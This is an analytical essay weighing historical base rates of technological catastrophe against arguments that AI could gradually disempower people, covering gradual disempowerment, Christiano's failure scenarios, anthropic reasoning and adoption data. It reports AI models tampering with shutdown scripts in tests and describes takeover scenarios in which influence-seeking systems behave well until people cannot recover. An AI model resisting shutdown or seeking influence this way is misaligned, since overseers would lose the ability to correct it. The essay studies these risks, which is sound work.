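In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that powerful technologies usually have social effects that nobody predicts, and that AI has already had such effects. They were answering critics, who often took "normal" to mean harmless. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the mental breakdowns of some people whose chatbots kept agreeing with them. Widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not appeared.

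Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, as the guide puts it more simply, is that many steps lie between a more capable model and its effect on society, and people can intervene at many of them. They think this would remain true even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many limits on a system's power, such as people's control over its access to money or machinery, lie outside the system. A model cannot remove those limits by redesigning itself, but people can remove them, and companies competing to automate more of their work have a reason to.

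In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed what the history of diffusion can show. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that slow diffusion is an argument about jobs and the economy, not about deliberate misuse. A hospital has to change its procedures before AI can help it, but someone attacking its computers does not have to reorganise anything. For misuse, they rely on the hope that defenders will gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

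The history of software security offers some reassurance about AI. For years, anyone could download programs that found software flaws at a scale no human expert could match. These became mainly defensive tools because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The early internet is less reassuring, because for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the transition to AI to be rough, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, which would leave defenders little time to prepare.

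They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Past corrections happened because institutions acted, so they are reassuring about AI only to the extent that institutions act now.

Other writers deny that AI is an ordinary technology, some while accepting that change may be slow. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governing AI and on making it do what people intend. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still seems "pretty abnormal", even if it takes decades. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the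 AI Debate* (2026), asks what has historically been normal for a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his answer as being that AI's effects on jobs look normal so far, but its risks do not, because models acquire abilities that even their developers did not expect.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better, which would leave no jobs for people. This is a little too simple, since people may want a human judge or nurse even when a machine is more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will move to tasks that machines do not yet do, above all specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. theahura anticipates this answer and argues that AI could learn to manage other AIs too.

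The replies seem right that how fast AI spreads is a separate question from what kind of technology it is. Earlier machines took over some human abilities and left people with others to sell, so the weavers' grandchildren could work in shops and offices. Slow diffusion gives people time to respond, but it is not evidence that they will still have something to bargain with at the end. Coal and oil spread gradually, over about two centuries, yet they have proved the hardest technology to correct.

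### Putting a number on the record

A more direct way to use history is to count the past cases that ended in catastrophe and divide by the total number of cases. This gives the base rate of catastrophe, which is a simple estimate of the risk for the next technology. But if none of three technologies ended in catastrophe, the estimate for the fourth would be zero, and three cases are too few to justify that.

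The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that, before looking at any cases, every true rate p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After s catastrophes in n cases, each possible rate deserves weight in proportion to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Averaging the rates with these weights gives

chance of catastrophe in the next case = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

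The rule in effect adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary good outcome to the record. These matter a lot when there are few real cases and hardly at all when there are thousands.

The average hides a wide range of possible rates, so it helps to ask how high the true rate could be. With no catastrophes in 20 cases, the usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

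(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 14%

| Record | Laplace estimate for the next case | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe in 3 cases | 20% | 63% |
| No catastrophe in 20 cases | 4.5% | 14% |
| One catastrophe in 20 cases | 9.1% | 22% |

Even twenty technologies without a catastrophe would not rule out a catastrophe rate of about one in seven. A 4.5% risk is not small either when people could not undo the harm in a lifetime.

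The estimate also depends heavily on how a single case is classified. Suppose that fossil energy is one of the 20 cases and that the other 19 did only repairable harm. The estimate is 4.5% if fossil energy counts as costly misdirection and 9.1% if it counts as a catastrophe. The right label depends largely on whether warming peaks below 2°C or reaches something like 2.7°C, which nobody will know for decades.

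Twenty is also a generous number, because there is no agreed list of twenty unsteered technologies. The car-centred city, the tomato harvester, the Dust Bowl, the corn blight, DDT, leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil energy make eight. If none of them counts as a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 10% chance that the next case will be one. Counting fossil energy as a catastrophe raises the estimate to 20%, and adding the war plans of 1914 as a second raises it to 27%. None of these estimates deserves much confidence, because the tomato harvester counts as much in them as the world's energy supply.

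### Why the count is weak evidence

The estimate depends partly on the starting assumption, because 20 cases are too few to correct a bad one. Laplace's rule adds one case of each kind to the record, while a common alternative adds half a case of each. The alternative gives 2.4% if none of the 20 cases was a catastrophe and 7.1% if one was, so counting fossil energy as a catastrophe would triple the estimate. Neither starting assumption is obviously better.

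The cases are not a random sample. Like the European Environment Agency's collections, any such list leaves out most harmless technologies and harms nobody has noticed yet. These gaps bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

The cases are also linked, although the rule treats them as independent. For example, cars burned leaded petrol and still burn oil. American regulators, pressed by the same environmental movement, acted against DDT, lead and CFCs within a single decade, so those three successes may be one success by one generation of institutions. Twenty linked cases might contain only as much information as eight independent ones, and the rule would then give 10% instead of 4.5% for a clean record.

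The rule assumes constant odds, but they have probably changed in both directions, so a rate calculated across the whole period describes neither the past nor the present very well. Before 1945 no weapon could have killed a large part of humanity in a day. But satellites now track pollution that no one could have measured in 1925, and most rich countries have agencies with the power to stop a dangerous product.

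Some cases are also unfinished, so it is too early to count them as cases without a catastrophe. Nitrate is still seeping into groundwater, resistant bacteria are still spreading, and nuclear arsenals have so far produced near misses but no nuclear war between the powers that built them.

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases that AI supposedly belongs with, matters even more. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with three predecessors. AI resembles nuclear technology because its harms could be global and irreversible, and the Industrial Revolution because it reorganises work across the economy. It also continues fifty years of change in computing, from the personal computer to the mobile phone.

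The estimate of AI's risk depends on which past cases it is compared with. Computing alone suggests many disruptions and no catastrophe. If the comparison is with steam, electricity, computers and the internet, Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, or 33% if climate change is counted as a catastrophe caused by steam. Nuclear weapons are a single case whose outcome is not yet known. Someone who expects AI systems to pursue their own aims might look instead at the terrible record of what happened to peoples who met better-armed colonists. Facts about past technologies are not enough to choose between these comparisons, because the choice depends on what AI is, which the two sides dispute.

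In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates, arguing that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk and no precise model of it, so any probability is someone's personal judgement. They consider an AI catastrophe caused by misunderstood or hidden goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero. Their example of such a risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Laplace's rule can never give zero, however long the record, so it would be unsuitable for estimating such a risk.

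That objection is fair, but it applies to optimists too. If no past case is similar enough to AI to give odds of disaster, history cannot give odds of a good outcome either. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid contradicting themselves because they use history to explain how new technology spreads slowly, not to estimate how often it turns out well. They openly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise. In doing so, they choose who has to prove their case, as officials did with leaded petrol in 1925.

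### What survivors could not have recorded

No list of past technologies could include one that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argued that people who judge such risks by their own past will underestimate them.

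Ćirković had explained the idea with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose that one particular catastrophe had a probability P of happening in the past, and that if it happened, it had a probability Q of leaving no human beings. People exist in a fraction 1 − PQ of all possible histories, and a fraction P(1 − Q) contains both the catastrophe and people. The share of surviving observers who find the catastrophe in their past is therefore

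P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening (P) and, if it happens, a 90% chance of killing everyone (Q). Only about 1.1% of survivors would find such a catastrophe in their past, so they would underestimate the danger about ninefold. If Q is 1%, 9.9% would find one, and the bias almost disappears. This bias therefore matters only for events that would probably kill everyone. It does not affect the record of dust storms, smoke deaths or even world wars, because plenty of people survive those and write about them.

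Max Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier looked for evidence that avoids the bias. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), they considered natural events that could destroy a planet or more. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such events happen less often than about once in a billion years. The method doesn't work for inventions, because it relies on estimates of when many planets formed, and nobody has comparable data on other civilisations that built AI.

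Some philosophers think the anthropic shadow does not exist. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that people have no such bias to correct for when they estimate catastrophic risks from history. An older example by the philosopher John Leslie shows the intuition. A prisoner faces fifty expert marksmen, who all fire, and she survives. She could never have observed her own death, but she should still suspect that they meant to miss.

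The disagreement makes a large difference. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first, one that each dangerous technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the other that the chance was 1%. Humanity would survive 20 such technologies 12% of the time under the first theory and 82% of the time under the second. If humanity did survive all 20, someone who counts survival as evidence would lower the probability of the 10% theory from 50% to about 13%. Someone who reasons that survivors were bound to find themselves alive would leave it at 50%. They disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as something they have learned or as something they assumed from the start.

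Thomas's side seems to have the better argument, because people are more likely to survive in a low-risk world. But survival is evidence only about technologies that people have already tried, such as DDT and the car, not about a machine that nobody had built at the time.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made that point by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. They have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Crutzen's remark about bromine compounds and the ozone layer gives an example of that luck.

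Bostrom's best-known thought experiment imagines that anyone could have released nuclear energy with glass, metal and a battery. Physicists did not know beforehand that it would take rare material and a large industry. Another of his examples is closer to drift. If the climate were much more sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could have ruined civilisation through small, sensible decisions, without anyone intending harm. A technology can count as a black ball for Bostrom without causing extinction. It need only devastate civilisation, which he defines as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than ten years.

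Laplace's rule has an odd consequence for the urn. After 20 draws without a black ball, the chance that the next one is black is 4.5%, but the chance of at least one in the next 20 draws is

1 − 21/41 ≈ 49%

After 10,000 draws without a black ball, the risk per draw is tiny, but the chance of a black ball in the next 10,000 draws is still about 50%. A long clean record is therefore reassuring about the next invention, but much less so about the next few centuries of inventions. The exact 50% comes from Laplace's starting assumption and deserves little trust, but the general point holds without it, because a small risk adds up if people keep taking it.

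An urn is a poor model of invention in some ways. People do not draw blindly, since they choose what to fund and can leave some research alone. Some inventions also protect against the harms of others, as vaccines do against diseases spread by air travel. And Bostrom's urn might contain no black balls, since he offers the idea as a hypothesis and does not estimate how many there are.

### Which outcomes the record can inform

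History is most informative about costly misdirection. If AI develops without anyone steering it, it will probably cause large and unfairly shared harm, and decades will probably pass before anyone responds effectively. People have usually repaired much of such harm when they could measure it, had a substitute and could compel companies to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most persuasive here, particularly for harms that spread through ordinary workplaces.

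The record is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Depending on how one counts the same events, the rate of catastrophe is anywhere from about 2% to more than 25%. The record shows that disaster is not the usual result of drift, but past corrections do not prove that disaster from AI is unlikely enough to ignore.

We can learn almost nothing about existential catastrophe from the record. Nobody would be left to record human extinction. People would still be alive to describe a permanent loss of human control, and no earlier technology has caused one. But looms, cars and power stations never put that kind of control at risk, because they could not make decisions for a government or run a company.

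## The argument that AI would remove the means of correction

Past corrections came from people whom governments and companies could not safely ignore. Dutch parents blocked streets and had votes, and American carmakers turned against leaded petrol because they had cars to sell. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence on people by gradually replacing them in the economy, culture and the state, until they permanently lose their influence over all three. This could happen without any machine rebelling. If the argument is right, past corrections are a poor guide to AI, because they all happened when institutions could not run without people.

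### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument consists of six claims:

1. People take part in large systems such as markets and governments, and these systems mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep the systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work and thought.
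3. If a system needs people less, they have less of both kinds of influence, and its results can drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Money, for example, buys political influence, which brings in more money.
6. If enough systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

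Most of the argument rests on the influence that people have without trying, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer with coffee mostly out of self-interest, without having to care about her, and she can pay because somebody needs her work.

The American economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so households largely determine what companies make. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Most households spend what they earn, so if labour's share fell towards zero, household spending would fall too unless the money reached people in some other way.

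The figures show that the economy needs people, but not that it serves them because it needs them. Workers gain power from that need only if they can withhold their work. American slave plantations depended completely on enslaved people, yet treated them worse than anyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have produced horrors, including genocide, but answer that even these systems relied on people, so people kept some influence and systems that neglected basic needs eventually collapsed. That collapse can take a very long time. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Dependence on people therefore seems to limit how badly a government can treat most of its population, without guaranteeing decent treatment. Automated farms would weaken that limit, because a government could then starve everyone who used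 to grow its food and still have food.

### How citizens could lose the power to reverse the change

A government that pays for its schools, courts and army mainly by taxing what people earn has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make states more responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his account.

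Companies in this country then find that AI does most jobs more cheaply than staff. A company that keeps its employees out of loyalty loses business to its rivals, so most companies replace them. Wages and income tax revenue fall, but the government also taxes the growing profits from AI and may collect more money than before. It now has more to lose from an AI company moving abroad than from a generation of children being badly taught, so it starts to see little financial return in spending on schools.

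Citizens could still vote, but many would live on government payments, which would give the government power over them. Strikes would give them no leverage, because nobody would need their work. In the past, crowds could threaten a revolt and soldiers could refuse to attack them, although soldiers did attack a crowd in Manchester in 1819. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. By the time a majority wanted to reverse the change, officials would have little to fear from ignoring that majority.

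Every step in this chain could look reasonable to the people taking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same kind of gradual process, in which each small decision saves time or money. It adds that a country whose armed forces relied on AI could not remove it without endangering its own security.

The step from taxes to political power is the one with a historical precedent. Rentier states live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while rulers use that income to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this parallel to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose any incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.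 This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries that spend heavily on their citizens but don't give them the power to vote their rulers out.

Political scientists disagree about how much of that lack of power comes from oil. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past over much longer periods, and concluded in 2011 that oil had not generally made countries less democratic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where a government's money comes from.

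In another respect, the danger from AI is greater than in oil states, because their rulers still need people to keep order. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on jobs, housing and benefits. A ruler with automated police might not have offered that spending.

### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be wealthier than ever, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by standard measures, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

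Relative disempowerment could easily pass for success. Suppose that people's total income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years people earn about 80% more than at the start, but their share of all income has fallen to

(1.02 / 1.10)³⁰ ≈ 10%

of what it was. Most households would think that things had gone well.

Wages alone might also give false reassurance for much of the transition to full automation. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until it does them all. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, probably because machines initially make the remaining human tasks more valuable but later compete with people for those tasks too.

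People can make a smaller share of decisions and still be better off, as patients are when they let surgeons direct an operation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. That distinction is fair, but it holds only if people can resume making the decisions themselves when the results turn bad. The argument for absolute disempowerment also assumes that nobody with power acts while necessities become unaffordable.

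### Christiano and Kasirzadeh

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began with the difference between what people can measure and what they want. For example, trial and error can find ways to reduce reported crime, but one way is to discourage victims from reporting it. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so the gap between the measure and the goal should widen. American traffic engineers had already created such a gap with level of service, using only a simple formula.

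Christiano thought people would at first notice a bad measure and replace it, as California did with that one. But as the systems became more complex, people would have to leave the repairs to AI as well, and that AI would also work towards something measurable. Eventually large attempts at repair would meet opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

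The second half of his essay describes a more sudden failure. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that sought influence for itself would also perform well, because good performance is a way to gain influence, so training might not remove it. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, influence-seeking systems would have little reason to keep behaving well. Automated forces might ignore their generals' orders. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by then mostly AI systems, would oppose it.

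In the comments below *What failure looks like*, however, he wrote that in his median outcome, people make AI follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A risk is decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline, as when a superintelligent system seizes control. Accumulative risks come from smaller disruptions that would wear down a society's resilience until some trigger caused an unrecoverable collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, surveillance, cyber attacks and lost jobs, which researchers usually treat as social problems and discuss separately from extinction.

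The Dust Bowl followed the accumulative pattern on a regional scale, since farmers had removed the grass for decades before a drought exposed the damage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that does not require a collapse. Companies could prosper and public services could improve while people lost their influence over both. This may be harder to correct, because the survivors of a collapse at least know that something went wrong.

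### Four claimed differences from earlier drift

These writers claim that AI differs from cars, fertiliser and coal in four ways that affect people's ability to correct problems. Each claim combines an observation with a prediction.

| Claimed difference | Observation | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Companies can copy a trained model far faster than they can train a person | Change will outrun the institutions that could correct it |
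| Generality | One model can write, program, translate and hold a conversation | AI will do nearly all mental work, so people will have no other jobs to move to |
| Replacement of the people who would correct it | Lawyers and doctors already delegate some work to AI, and some skills fade without practice | People will lose political power as well as skill |
| Systems that act to preserve their course | Companies lobby for profitable technologies, and some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests | AI systems will block correction across a whole society |

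Speed matters only in comparison with how long people take to respond. Correction succeeds if

correction lag < time until people lose the power to correct

In the civilian cases people never lost the power to correct the technology, so even leaded petrol was eventually corrected, after a 96-year lag. With AI, they might lose that power before they use it. If Christiano's 2019 essay counts as the first credible warning, effective correction would come in 2041 with a lag as long as the one for CFCs in rich countries, or in 2080 with one as long as the American lag for leaded petrol. Nobody knows when people would lose the power to correct AI, if they ever do, though slow diffusion would postpone that date.

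The claim about generality concerns where displaced workers go. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to know which sums to do and why, so they moved to that work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both. Their account of earlier machines is a historical observation, but their claim that AI will leave displaced workers no other work to move to is a forecast about abilities AI does not yet fully have.

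*The enrichment paradox* (2026) formally models how people lose skills to AI. In the model, people keep their abilities until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on its scale. Beyond that point, human skill collapses instead of declining gradually, and recovery takes longer than any institution plans ahead. Occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their skill.

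The threshold is a prediction, and it is hard to say what 0.85 would mean for a real product. The paper does cite one relevant observation, that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected adenomas, growths that can become cancer, at a 21% lower rate once the AI was gone. But neither the model nor the finding covers political power, and a country whose doctors had lost a skill could still vote to make them practise it.

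*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. It suggests that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. A team whose human member mostly approves the AI's drafts might win because it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less well. This plausibly links individual habits to institutions, but the paper distinguishes what it studied from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

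*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the structural loss as a flow chart that runs from capable AI to lost jobs to lost autonomy. The chart sets out the argument clearly but does not test it.

The evidence that AI systems will protect themselves comes mostly from experiments. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, some models tampered with a script that would have shut them down, which is far easier than defeating a government. But a system can also become hard to remove without protecting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off a system, yet hardly dare to because hospitals or payments would stop. Correction then depends on whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, which is easier with independent backup systems, staff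 who still know the work and rehearsed transitions. Seed companies could drop the vulnerable corn in 1970 because they had kept such a backup.

### Can owners keep control without working?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity would therefore lose economic power. Income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are so easy to copy. Governments could also tax those wages. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that the human owner of a company run by AI has no natural reason to let the company's assets serve the AI's own purposes.

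Because few people own much capital, the critique suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new act of generosity every year.

Kulveit replied in the comments that taxes and property rights both depend on a state that enforces them, so this solution relies more on the state just as the state needs its citizens less. The critic answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but the state's reasons for protecting it could change. A government that seized everyone's savings today would ruin the economy that supports it, but if citizens produced nothing, seizing their savings would harm the government much less.

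Ownership can also lose its value during rapid change. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way, at the time of the comment, to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three leading AI companies.

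Kulveit considers formal authority an even weaker protection. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over what it collects or how the government spends it. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully, since Parliament fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II was later overthrown. This is a good objection to using the example as a model of gradual change, but the example still shows that a title can long outlast the power that came with it.

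The critique concedes that most people could lose power to a small group of owners, executives and officials, but doubts that this group would lose control too. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Both figures are personal judgements.

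Ordinary harms could go uncorrected even if humanity kept control of AI in the strict sense. The people who profited from leaded petrol and coal rarely started the efforts to limit their use. If a few dozen people controlled AI and no longer needed anyone else, the people suffering the harm could not make them stop.

### Noticing and resisting in time

The critique also argues that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens. Unlike a sudden takeover, which leaves no second chance, a slow loss of influence would give people time to study the problem, and AI could help them understand it and negotiate a solution.

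The sociological objection is that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cites Winner on technological determinism, the view that technology largely sets its own course and society follows. He thinks the gradual scenarios remain too close to this view because their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies resist through strikes, riots and laws. His examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the American screenwriters who struck for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, and argues that fear of advanced AI could provoke enough resistance to redirect or stop it before it arrives.

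The scenarios do allow too little for resistance. But the screenwriters won their rules because studios still needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. The Luddites had much less of it, and the government sent troops against them. The examples suggest that resistance works best early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting. Jedlička himself warns that past recoveries may reflect survivorship bias and do not guarantee another.

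Early action requires people to notice the problem, but there is no established test for lost influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people had ceded their authority. It also says that researchers still need a formal framework to define the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws, but nobody knows what values would be dangerous.

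Honest AI advisers might help, but only if people wanted them. The critique tests its position with a story in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells them bad news, and governments favour systems that justify what they already want to do. In the story, people who still hear warnings then sound like one more political faction. Rival countries also fail to agree on limits, because neither will let the other's AI inspect its code and training data.

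The critic found this story more convincing than expected but still unlikely, reasoning that AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that this honesty might extend to other subjects. The critic also argued that only a few governments and companies would need to agree, and that their leaders would have strong selfish reasons to avoid losing control.

Even people who see the problem may find it expensive to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI's autonomy, rules that keep people involved in important decisions, and taxes on AI revenue. The more these measures cost, the more companies gain by evading them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

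### Would aligned AI be enough?

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that disempowerment happens by default even if AI systems do what their users and developers want, because people will voluntarily hand them more and more power. According to the critique, however, handing decisions to AI that is more capable and better motivated than people could be a very good outcome, and might even increase people's effective control over their circumstances.

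Much of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does roughly what its developer wants and resolves conflicts tolerably well. He agrees that AI which carried out humanity's considered wishes would solve the problem. With the weaker kind, somebody has to decide whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the institution, officials may come to approve whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. The critic asks why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's instructions. They might, but unless a rule bound every department, those that made the change would work more slowly than those that did not.

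In 2019 comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, doubted that a world only partly under human control could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they could no longer reverse it, he thought, they would go on to lose nearly everything. The later critique makes a similar point, with a scenario of millions of AIs researching alignment much faster than people can.

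This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence slowly over a century, but only if they use the remedy once they have it. General Motors' researchers knew in the 1920s that alcohol could replace lead in petrol, yet lead was used anyway. Christiano accepted that the stage at which people could still act might be short. He thought an outright takeover might follow within about a year of AI development going badly wrong.

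## Evidence so far on whether AI drift can be corrected

People can correct AI drift only if they act before they lose the power to do so. Nobody can measure how long they have, but there is evidence on how fast AI systems improve, how much companies depend on them, and how quickly companies and governments respond when something goes wrong.

### Fast models, slower firms

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In March 2026, METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the increase since GPT-4.

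If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(365/d)

METR estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, which is yearly growth of about 4-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold. The estimate since 2024 is the least certain because it depends on the fewest models, and revising the set of tasks alone shortened it from 109 days to 89. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The tasks test research and software skills, so a long horizon does not mean that a model could do other work, such as running a hospital ward, for as long.

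Even the slowest estimate implies very fast progress, and the test has since become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tasks.

American firms have adopted AI much more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of them used it between November 2025 and January 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that 22% did by the end of July 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2030. Adoption often speeds up once a technology is familiar, so it could happen sooner.

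Older figures from the same survey are not comparable. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, reports that 4.6% of firms used AI at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025. But the Census Bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joined the two series would show adoption nearly doubling within a few months, mostly because the question had changed.

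The July figure suggests that AI adoption had only paused when some analysts thought it had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old question that the share of workers at firms using AI had recently fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. On the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported flat results of 17–20% from December to early May. Firms had predicted the July figure quite well, telling the Census Bureau in the winter that adoption would reach 22% within six months. In July they expected it to rise another 3 percentage points by early 2027.

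Counting firms gives a corner shop as much weight as a bank. Adoption in the winter was 32% when weighted by employment, and 60–70% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Workers may also use AI when their employer hasn't adopted it. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

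Most of this use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Tran cites a February survey in which about half of the firms using AI did not appear to use it for any of the specified tasks. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 89% saw no effect on productivity over three years. The 69% is much higher than the Census Bureau's adoption figure, presumably because the survey covered different firms and counted more kinds of AI.

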